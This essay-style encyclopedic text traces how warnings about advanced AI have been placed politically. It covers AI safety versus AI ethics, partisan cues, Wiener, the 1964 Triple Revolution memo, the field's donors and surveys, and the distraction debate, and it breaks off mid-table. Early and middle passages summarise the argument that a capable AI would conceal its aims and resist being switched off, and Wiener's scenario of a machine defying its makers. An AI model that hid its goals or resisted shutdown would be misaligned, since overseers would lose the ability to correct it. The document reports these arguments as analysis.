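# AI Safety and the Political Left: How Warnings About Advanced AI Have Been Framed Across the Spectrum

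## What would it mean for AI safety to be left-wing?

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, above all from systems that escape human control. For most of its history, the field was small and had little connection to party politics. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators, trade unions, clergy, investors and campaign donors began to take positions on AI safety, and they disagree about where it belongs politically. Some critics on the left call it a distraction invented by billionaires, while some on the right call it a left-wing pretext for censorship. Others treat it as a labour issue, and many of its advocates insist that it is nonpartisan.

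The disagreement is partly about AI and partly about what makes a cause left-wing. A cause can count as left-wing because leftists support it, because its supporters blame what the left blames, because they demand what the left demands, or because left-wing leaders speak for it. Warnings about AI often meet some of these criteria but not others.

### AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety researchers worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out the usual argument. Engineers can probably build a machine that far exceeds people in the skills needed to gain power, perhaps quite soon. Unless they give it goals that fit human values, it may end up with other goals. A capable system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because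 it can't achieve the goal while off, so it may conceal its aims until nobody can stop it. Häggström, who works mostly on AI safety, concedes that nobody has strictly proved the step about goals but thinks it would be foolish to ignore. This is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

AI ethics is research and advocacy on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation. A typical concern is a police force using a facial recognition system that misidentifies Black people more often than white people.

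AI safety and AI ethics researchers have little contact. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model grade how far each one engaged with the other field's concerns. They classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. Words like "injustice" and "facial recognition" turned up almost only in the ethics papers, and talk of catastrophic risk almost only in the safety papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, likewise found two clusters with fragile links between them. Much of this is probably ordinary specialisation, since a paper on software robustness has no particular reason to discuss racial bias. Few papers are openly hostile. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted only 32 that rejected the other field's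 framing outright, although ethics papers did so more than four times as often as safety papers. The dispute is more heated in public, and much of it concerns the distraction claim, that talk of future AI catastrophe draws attention and resources from present harms.

AI ethics plainly shares a good deal of vocabulary with the contemporary left. It does not follow that AI safety is the right-wing field.

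### The political camps

The left comprises the movements and parties that prioritise equality and limits on private economic power: socialists, trade unions, progressives and much of the academic left. American liberals and the Democratic Party overlap with the left but sometimes disagree with it. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that in 2026 New York's centrist Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause on new data centres. The progressive state senator Kristen Gonzalez, who had earlier wanted a three-year pause, then toured the state to press Hochul to sign a further bill.

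The tech right is the part of the American right made up of investors, founders and officials who want AI built fast and with little regulation. According to RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025), the writer Richard Hanania seems to have coined the name in 2023 for Elon Musk, David Sacks, Marc Andreessen and other Silicon Valley figures who were moving towards Donald Trump. Their move was a sharp change for an industry that had given Democrats 70 to 80 percent of its political donations since around 2000.

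National populists such as Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri distrust large technology companies and global elites. An essay in The American Conservative describes the populist base as mainly working-class whites and its coalition with the tech right as loose. The two camps want different things from the coalition. According to a commentary in The Japan Times (2025), Andreessen sees Trumpism as a way for Silicon Valley to escape progressive ideology and the rules that the Biden administration wanted to impose on AI. Bannon sees an unrestrained Silicon Valley as another form of neoliberal globalism.

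Vice President J. D. Vance told a venture-capital summit that he was "a proud member" of both camps, as Walter Russell Mead reported for the Hudson Institute. Yet days after technology executives attended Trump's second inauguration, Vance said on television that big tech had too much power, according to R Street Institute's *Can Trump Hold the Tech Right and Populist Right Together?* He had earlier said on the same programme that the companies should be broken up, which many progressives would also support.

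### Four tests

A view is left-wing by *membership* if the people who hold it are left-wing on other issues. Many early adherents of AI safety came from two overlapping communities. One was effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good by evidence and reasoning, and a major funder of AI safety. The other was the rationalists, the online community around the site LessWrong, where much early AI safety argument appeared. Most effective altruists place themselves left of centre, and very few call themselves right-wing, with libertarians a visible minority. By membership alone, this part of the field would count as moderately left-wing. But its opponents do not seem to choose their targets by how left-wing they are. Leicht, a writer on AI politics, calls safety advocates perhaps the least left-aligned and most pro-technology of the tech right's adversaries, yet they appear to be its main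 target.

A movement's *diagnosis* is what it blames for a problem. Left-wing accounts of AI tend to blame the people and institutions that own it. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy, a progressive, complains that her own side talks overwhelmingly about economic structure and struggles to move the public. An AI safety researcher usually starts with the fact that nobody knows how to give a very capable system reliably good goals, which would still be true if a ministry or a workers' cooperative owned the system. The two diagnoses can be combined, because competition for profit may be why companies press on before anyone has solved that problem.

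A cause's *remedy* is what it demands, and this can differ greatly from the politics of its members. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of AI safety, counts himself among the "old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians", after the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein. Libertarians hold that government rests on force and should do little. Yet Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, asks for a law and an international treaty to halt development of more capable AI. Governments would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If diplomacy failed, they would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with conventional weapons.

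Yudkowsky argues from libertarian premises for a state ban on a technology. He thinks the rules for a product should depend on how far its harm reaches. If it endangers only customers who understand the risk, the matter is between them and the company. Cigarette smoke reaches bystanders, so cities and countries may try different rules and people can decide where to live. A superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people on the other side of the planet, so he thinks only a treaty would be enough. His explanation of the danger is also politically mixed. He mainly blames the difficulty of controlling something smarter than its makers when there may be no chance to recover from a first failure. But he also argues, as a Marxist might, that stopping one executive or one company would change nothing, because shareholders would replace the executive and rivals would buy the chips.

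The ban itself is not clearly a left-wing remedy. It restrains some of the richest companies in the world, which is a left-wing aim, but it redistributes nothing and gives workers no say. Yudkowsky models it on the nuclear non-proliferation regime, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite their hostility to each other.

*Alliance* concerns which leaders speak for a cause, and it can hide large differences over diagnosis. In 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill with a clause that barred states from regulating AI for ten years, a form of preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes opposition from the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Ed Markey, union leaders, religious conservatives, Bannon and the far-right congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene. The Senate struck the clause out by 99 votes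 to 1. Greene and Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected to the clause for reasons that had little to do with human extinction. Greene said it violated states' rights, and Paxton wanted to save a new Texas law that protected children.

Opponents of AI rules also have unlikely allies. Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, point to a UK Parliament report that cites two American organisations for the same worry, that large companies could use remote AI risks to win rules in their own favour. One is Andreessen Horowitz, the venture-capital firm that Andreessen co-founded, which funds AI start-ups. The other is the Open Markets Institute, an antitrust group at whose events the progressive senator Elizabeth Warren regularly speaks. Mehlman and Perault take this as evidence that the real division is now between people who trust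 regulation and people who doubt it. Perault heads AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, so he has an interest in an account that puts some of the left on his employer's side. The overlap was real, but it was limited to this one complaint.

### How an issue becomes partisan

Few voters will read technical documents such as a draft treaty on AI chips, so many rely on partisan cues, which are signals from a party or its leaders about what people like them think. Joe Allen, an AI critic who works on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf that people look to politicians "for social proof". When the parties send different cues, the result can be polarisation, a growing gap between their positions. The gap may open on some questions before others. For example, voters of both parties can be equally worried about AI but disagree about what the government should do.

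Climate change is the standard example. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, notes that the Senate passed amendments to the Clean Air Act unanimously in 1970. The House passed further amendments by 401 to 25 in 1990, with the Republican Jim Inhofe among the sponsors. Over the next seven years conservatives fought the Kyoto Protocol, which set mandatory limits on greenhouse gases, and attacked the science as well as the cost. In 2015 Inhofe, by then a senator, threw a snowball on the Senate floor to mock global warming. Voters also diverged. In 2001, 72 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans attributed warming to human pollution; in March 2026 the figures were 90 and 28 percent, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* The gap over policy is about as wide, with 87 percent of Democrats and 31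 percent of Republicans telling Pew Research Center (2026) that the federal government does too little. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, compared nearly 200 opinion polls with the content of news coverage and ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans. They attribute the growth of Republican scepticism to a backlash against cues from leading Democrats.

If they are right, a cause can lose one party's voters because of who supports it, and something similar may have begun on a small scale with AI. Humans First, a group that calls itself conservative and is chaired by a Tea Party veteran, organised protests against data centres in the summer of 2026. Liberals with anti-Trump signs joined the protests. By August, Axios reported, conservative outlets were disavowing the group, and it faced accusations of being a left-aligned front.

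Cues do not explain every division, however. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that exposure to news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate scepticism among conservatives but had no influence on their rejection of evolution. Some objections to AI may be more like the objection to evolution. Allen considers the attempt to create something greater than the human mind blasphemous, and he probably reached that view without cues from politicians.

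Political scientists also say that a party "owns" an issue when voters trust that party more than the other on it. Neither American party owned AI in the autumn of 2026. Republicans had a small lead in a New York Times/Siena poll, reported in Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026). A few weeks later, Democrats had a small lead in Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), with many respondents unsure or trusting neither party. In the Associated Press-NORC poll covered in Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), few people thought either party had an advantage. Small leads in opposite directions within a month suggest that most voters have not made up their minds.

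### Two left-wing views of the machine

Left-wing views about machines long predate computers, and one old hope is that automation will free people from work. Paul Lafargue, a French socialist and Karl Marx's son-in-law, argued in *The Right to Be Lazy* (1883) that machinery could cut the working day to three hours, and he scolded workers for demanding a right to work. Later socialist plans for full automation descend from this hope.

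The rival view is that employers use automation as a weapon against workers. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Marx remarked that one could write a whole history of the inventions since 1830 that served to arm capital against workers' revolts. One of his examples was the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that mill owners wanted because it made them less dependent on skilled spinners, who often went on strike. The historian David Noble made a similar case in *Forces of Production* (1984). After the Second World War, manufacturers could have automated machine tools by recording a skilled machinist's movements and playing them back. Most preferred a system that engineers programmed in an office, partly, Noble argued, to take control away from workers on the shop floor.

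The same person can hold both views. Marx thought workers had needed time to learn to distinguish machinery from capital's use of it. Oscar Wilde expressed both views in *The Soul of Man under Socialism* (1891): "At present machinery competes against man. Under proper conditions machinery will serve man." Wilde's "proper conditions" meant common ownership. Both the hope and the fear depend on who owns the machine, and neither obviously accounts for a machine that stops obeying its owner.

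## Where did warnings about intelligent machines stand politically before 2020?

Norbert Wiener worried both about who would own automatic machines and about machines that would stop obeying their owners. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In the late 1940s he took his worries to the trade unions. By the 2010s, people who feared mass unemployment and people who feared human extinction had little to do with each other, and some people saw AI safety as a libertarian cause.

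### Wiener and the unions

Wiener worked on anti-aircraft aiming systems during the Second World War and afterward was unwilling to help the military. When a researcher asked him for a paper about guided missiles, Wiener (1947) refused in an open letter in *The Atlantic Monthly*. He wrote that scholars normally shared information with anyone who seriously wanted it, but that the government's conduct during and after the war had forced him to reconsider.

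Two years later a large corporation asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic control mechanisms. He turned the company down and wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, Wiener (1949) explained that a small, cheap computer connected to instruments and motors would lead to "the factory without employees". These machines would replace human judgement, as earlier ones had replaced muscle. He expected a crisis within ten to twenty years, or within two if a war made it urgent to replace workers who had gone to fight.

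Wiener knew that his own refusal would achieve little, because somebody else would soon have the same idea. He therefore offered Reuther two options and promised to support either. The union could get ahead of the corporations by helping to produce the machines and securing the profits for an organisation that served labour, or it could try to suppress the ideas altogether. Both were left-wing remedies, since the first would have given workers a share of ownership and the second something like a veto. According to the LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, Reuther replied with interest and the two men met, but Wiener's approaches never led to the joint planning he wanted. Wiener already thought union officials were poorly prepared. In a passage reprinted by Radical Notes as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he described them as experts in wage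 disputes who had come straight from the shop floor into administration, with no chance to study larger questions about the future of labour.

Wiener wrote about loss of control in the same year. The New York Times commissioned his essay "The Machine Age" but never ran it, and the draft stayed in MIT's archives until a scholar found it in 2012. The journalist John Markoff published excerpts in 2013. Wiener predicted that a factory worker doing routine work might become "not worth hiring at any price", and that existing attitudes to workers would make this new industrial revolution unmercifully cruel. A few paragraphs later, he warned that machines would do what people asked for, which might not be what they should have asked for. He also warned that a machine that learned from experience might defy its makers, and that this danger would grow as they gave it more independence.

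By 1960 Wiener was writing mainly about control. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) began with a draughts program that could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of training, with tactics that could surprise him. A faster machine with a more serious job might finish before anyone understood what it was doing, when it would be too late to intervene. Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they gave the machine was the one they really wanted. He imagined a learning machine that had trained on war games and controlled nuclear weapons. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. He also compared the problem to slavery, because a master wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

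Another of Wiener's examples was a bottle factory programmed to maximise production. The owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before realising he should have stopped the machine. A union that had followed Wiener's earlier advice and built its own automatic factories could have made the same mistake. Wiener didn't draw that conclusion himself, and the 1960 article doesn't mention unions.

### The Triple Revolution

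The labour half of his warning reached the White House in March 1964, when the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, with copies to the Secretary of Labor and the leaders of both parties in Congress. The signatories included Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin, leaders of the radical student movement; the socialist Michael Harrington; James Boggs, a Black Marxist who worked in a Detroit car plant; and the chemist and peace campaigner Linus Pauling. The three revolutions in the memorandum were nuclear weapons, the demand for human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

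The Ad Hoc Committee argued that most Americans got the right to consume through a job. Machines were producing more with fewer workers, and the people they displaced could not buy the goods the machines could make, so factories sat idle while people lived in poverty. The committee estimated that more than eight million people wanted work but had none, about twice the official figure. Black Americans were suffering most, with unemployment more than double the white rate.

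Its central demand was an adequate income for everyone as a right, whether or not they worked. It also wanted public works, up to a million low-cost homes a year, higher taxes on excess profits and a network of democratic planning agencies. The government would use its licensing power to regulate "the speed and direction of cybernation" and so reduce hardship. But the signatories rejected proposals to slow technical change until industry could adapt, and asked for more cybernation under public planning. Boggs and the economist Robert Theobald thought even the public works were out of date, because machines would take the new conventional jobs too.

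The committee feared that civilisation could end, but only through nuclear weapons. Nobody on it seems to have connected the weapons with computers, as Wiener had four years earlier. In its account, the machines were obedient and abundance required only a fairer system of distribution, which is roughly the hope that Lafargue and Wilde had expressed in the nineteenth century.

Some radicals considered the memorandum too mild. In reply, Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) accepted its analysis but argued that capitalism could never resolve the paradox of growing output and disappearing wages. Congress created a commission to study the matter, and the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress' *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) concluded that technology eliminates particular jobs but not work. The memorandum had put unemployment at 5.5 percent and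 treated that figure as an underestimate, but the rate fell below 4 percent in 1966. The forecast looked wrong within two years, and guaranteed income was no longer associated with computers.

### Weizenbaum's refusal

Joseph Weizenbaum followed Wiener in refusing to support some research in his own field. Pörksen recounts that Weizenbaum fled the Nazis, became a professor at MIT and wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. He was disturbed when users confided in it and when some psychiatrists suggested that such programs could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do certain things even if they could, such as stand in for people where respect, understanding and love were essential. He also opposed research with irreversible effects that nobody could foresee. His example was automatic speech recognition, which the military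 was funding and which he expected governments to use for eavesdropping.

Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, described the book as an argument about immoral uses of computers. Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought that even readers who knew computers well would benefit from the challenge to their moral criteria. Weizenbaum criticized what the University of St Andrews lecture notes *Computer Power and Human Reason* call the "imperialism of instrumental reason", the habit of turning every moral question into a technical one. He did not try to prove AI impossible. He told of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed widespread use of landmines instead.

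Weizenbaum shared Wiener's fear that people might not understand a machine until after it had acted, and he thought this had already happened with large programs that no single person understood. He feared that officials would use such programs to avoid responsibility, but he did not expect the programs to develop purposes of their own. He also believed that computers had helped American institutions to survive when they might otherwise have had to change. This diagnosis was left-wing, but his remedy relied mostly on individual conscience. He wanted scientists to say no, and offered little in the way of laws or organisations.

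### From Good to the Singularity Institute

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could then design even better ones. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the term "intelligence explosion" to his 1965 paper. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

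The argument depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) starts from Good's passage and treats this as a question about returns on investment. If a gain of one unit in ability lets a machine find a further half unit, then a quarter, and so on, the gains add up to two units and growth gradually stops. If each gain leads to another at least as large, growth continues until something else stops it. Workers and employers don't appear in this argument. Good was hopeful, and opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good later suspected that "survival" should have read "extinction".

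Good's most eager audience, the Extropians, also hoped for an intelligence explosion. Their movement grew up around *Extropy*, a magazine that the philosopher Max More and the lawyer Tom Bell founded in California in 1988. Extropians wanted technology to end ageing and expand intelligence, and they mostly wanted the state not to interfere. An early list of their principles included "spontaneous order", a term taken from the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek. Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom, later a philosopher at Oxford, wrote on the Extropians' mailing list. Other transhumanists (people who favour using technology to enhance humans) were further left. Bostrom co-founded a rival association in 1998, and its long-serving director, the sociologist James Hughes, wanted governments to make enhancement safe and available to everyone.

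Ted Kaczynski, the most notorious opponent of technology in the 1990s, hated the left. He killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. *The Washington Post* printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, in September 1995 after he offered to stop killing if it was published. Kaczynski predicted that people would leave more and more decisions to machines, until switching them off would amount to suicide. The manifesto opens with a long attack on leftists, whom he accused of feelings of inferiority. He told opponents of technology to keep leftists out of the movement because he thought they were collectivists who would want to use technology once they controlled it.

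Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read Kaczynski's passage about machines in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and saw some merit in it before he noticed who had written it. Kaczynski had badly injured one of Joy's friends. In his April 2000 *Wired* essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Joy warned that robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines might copy themselves out of control. He asked scientists to give up some lines of research and partly blamed the competitive pressures of global capitalism, which was unusual for a technology executive. The essay caused a stir, but no major party or union took up the issue.

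Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in the same year, at age twenty. He originally wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. Within a few years he decided that it would not be benevolent unless its designers first solved a hard technical problem, and the institute turned to that problem. Peter Thiel, the libertarian co-founder of PayPal, became its best-known early donor in 2006. His foundation gave about $1.6 million in all, according to the institute's list of contributors. Thiel also invested in DeepMind, a company developing the kind of AI the institute warned about. DeepMind's founders had met him through one of the institute's conferences.

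Bostrom brought the argument into universities. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the case to a wider audience. Larger donors followed. Elon Musk, who had given money to politicians of both parties, pledged $10 million for AI safety research in 2015. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism (EA), made AI risk a priority at about the same time and in 2017 awarded Yudkowsky's institute $3.75 million over three years, more than twice Thiel's total. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In the 2016 election Moskovitz announced $20 million in donations to help defeat Donald Trump, while Thiel gave $1.25 million to help elect him.

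### What the members believed

Readers of LessWrong, the rationalists' main site, answered questions about their politics every year or two. The first results, published in 2009 as *Survey Results*, probably did the most to support the idea that these readers were libertarians. Libertarians were the largest group, at 45 percent of the 138 people who gave a usable answer, but liberals and socialists together outnumbered them by 70 to 62. In *2011 Survey Results*, which had a much larger sample, liberals outnumbered libertarians.

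| LessWrong survey | Respondents | Libertarian | Liberal | Socialist or social democratic | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 45.0% | 38.4% | 12.3% | 4.3% |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 32.3% | 34.5% | 26.6% | 2.8% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 25.2% | 27.7% | 38.9% | 4.5% |
| 2023 | 558 | 25.2% | 32.3% | 28.6% | 2.0% |

A change in labels makes some of this movement look larger than it was. In 2014 the organisers changed "Socialist" to "Social Democratic" without changing the description, and about eight percent of respondents seem to have switched to it from "Liberal". The combined share of liberals and socialists still rose from about half in 2009 to two thirds in 2014. One user who reanalysed the 2011 data found that long-standing members were more libertarian. He suggested this was because the site had grown out of Overcoming Bias, a fairly libertarian blog, and had since attracted more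 readers outside America. Libertarians came first again in *2022 Survey Results*, with 33.9 percent to the liberals' 27.3, but only 186 people took part and the organiser had accidentally let them write in their own labels.

Conservatives made up less than 5 percent of respondents in every year in the table. In 2014, 221 respondents belonged to the Democratic Party and 55 to the Republican Party. Only 29 identified with neoreaction, a small anti-democratic movement that outsiders often associated with the site. Respondents also rated a basic income 3.9 out of 5 on average. The committee of 1964 had supported the idea, but so do some libertarians, as a replacement for the welfare state.

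Effective altruists were further left. In the *EA Survey 2017 Series*, 64.8 percent of respondents described themselves as left-leaning, 8.7 percent as libertarian, 8.1 percent as centrist and 3.3 percent as right-leaning, excluding 785 people who skipped the question. In the 2022 survey, which 3,567 people answered, 76.6 percent leaned left and 2.9 percent leaned right.

These surveys relied on volunteers and covered communities rather than AI safety researchers. Many LessWrong readers were not especially worried about AI. In 2011, 16.5 percent named AI as the risk they feared most, slightly fewer than named an engineered pandemic. The liberals in these surveys may also have had little in common with the left of trade unions and socialist parties.

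As far as the surveys can show, then, the claim that the field was right-wing is wrong about its members. The claim that it was libertarian is more accurate. It fits the Extropians, Thiel and a large minority on LessWrong, and it fits Yudkowsky fairly well, but it doesn't fit effective altruists or Moskovitz, whose money mattered more by the late 2010s. Critics who later charged that these communities shared a harmful ideology could point to real links between them, but their members did not vote alike.

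The field's requests may have made it look more libertarian than its members were. Before 2020 it mostly wanted private donors to fund work in mathematics and philosophy. It had few proposals for legislation and no connection with organised labour, so a social democrat and a follower of Hayek could both support it without compromising their politics. Its social make-up can't have helped its image on the left either, since 96 percent of respondents to LessWrong's 2009 survey were men.

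### How extinction and unemployment became separate fears

Wiener's two warnings fared differently partly because he gave a date for only one. More than a million American factory workers did lose their jobs to automation from the 1960s on, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, but most people who lost work eventually found other work. In 1950 the union had settled for a contract with General Motors that tied annual raises to productivity, so that its members would share the gains from new equipment without owning it. With that contract, the union had little reason to consult Wiener about machines that disobey.

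The left already had a cause concerned with human extinction, the campaign against nuclear weapons, and it had identifiable governments to protest against. The loss-of-control argument offered no such target, since nobody was close to building a machine that could escape human control. Mathematicians and futurists kept the argument alive, and later a few rich people from the technology industry paid them to work on it. They inherited I. J. Good's version, in which the machine soon surpasses everyone. Unemployment seems minor by comparison, because superintelligence would leave no workers if it went badly and no need for wages if it went well.

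Some of those warning about advanced AI did discuss jobs. Bostrom devoted part of *Superintelligence* to the possibility that machines would replace human workers as cars had replaced horses. But in 2013, as economists were again forecasting mass automation, Yudkowsky argued in a long essay that AI was not responsible for the unemployment of the time, and that economic policy was a likelier cause. On the left, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams's *Inventing the Future* (2015) revived the programme of 1964, demanding full automation and a basic income. They worried about who would benefit from the machines and assumed that people would stay in charge of them.

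Even Wiener's admirers on LessWrong discussed his fears in separate posts. In *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a contributor judged that automation had raised unemployment far less than Wiener expected. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* is about the war game and the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom nearly drowns him. In that post, the contributor was struck by how closely Wiener had anticipated LessWrong's arguments about AI.

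## Why did many on the left reject warnings of AI catastrophe?

By 2020 a growing number of computer scientists were studying harms that had little to do with either of Wiener's fears. Timnit Gebru, a co-founder of Black in AI, helped lead an AI ethics team at Google. That year she worked on *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the kind of system that later powered ChatGPT. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warned about the energy these models used, the prejudice in the web pages they learned from, and how easily people mistake fluent text for understanding. They wanted research to move beyond ever larger models, but Google was heading toward them.

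Google's managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper, which she had co-written with the linguist Emily Bender, or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions, and in December 2020 the company said it had accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. An MIT Technology Review headline called it "the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google". Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). According to Time, it studies the industry's dependence on badly paid workers, many of them in poorer countries, and the beliefs of the people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

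Relations between AI ethics and AI safety were already poor. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just joined OpenAI to work on safety, said the two communities "despise each other" and compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python. Häggström expected equal hostility from both sides but found that calls for the other side to leave the limelight came overwhelmingly from AI ethics.

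The dispute reached the newspapers in the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May. Elon Musk signed it, and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier in March 2023.

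The letter calling for an AI pause cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper in support, and Gebru, Bender and two co-authors replied within days. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them agreeing with some recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objecting to "fearmongering and AI hype" about "powerful digital minds". Their diagnosis was left-wing and their remedy fairly left-wing. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* blames AI's harms on "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asks for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

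On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak freely, signed it. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed the letter asking them to pause. Critics on the left could now point to executives who were still building a technology they warned might cause human extinction.

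### The distraction claim

In late June 2023, four weeks after the extinction statement, *Nature*'s editors told readers in an editorial to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called narratives of existential risk unconstructive fearmongering. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, quotes and disputes the editorial. That autumn, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned that hypothetical harms would draw money and legislative attention away from existing ones.

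Some critics on the left argued that legislators, journalists and foundations have limited time and money for AI, and spend a growing share of it on the risk of extinction instead of on problems such as biased hiring software or deepfake pornography. In their view, people harmed by those problems get less help because of a disaster that may never happen.

It is doubtful that the attention given to extinction risk would otherwise have gone to present harms. Häggström points out that two neighbouring fields may compete for a fixed amount of attention, but that alarm about one may also increase the total. A senator who first hears about AI through an extinction warning may go on to hold a hearing on facial recognition. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) look for evidence that extinction risk has crowded present harms out of legislation,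 and find little. Their main example is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They have a stake in the answer, since Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute. The example is also less conclusive than they suggest, because the vetoed bill occupied Californian legislators for months before it failed.

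Whether existential risk is a distraction also depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a prominent critic of the industry, called the risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, any money spent on it is wasted, even if none is taken from AI ethics. But if the danger is real, smaller problems are no reason to call it a distraction. Many on the left sided with Whittaker because they thought language models only predict text. Häggström complains that ethicists who dismiss the danger rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for it.

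### Testing for distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction talk makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

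Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI. The control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

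The extinction headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim held for individuals, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms. Their effects on those ratings, compared with the control group, were as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
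|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occurred | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occurred | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

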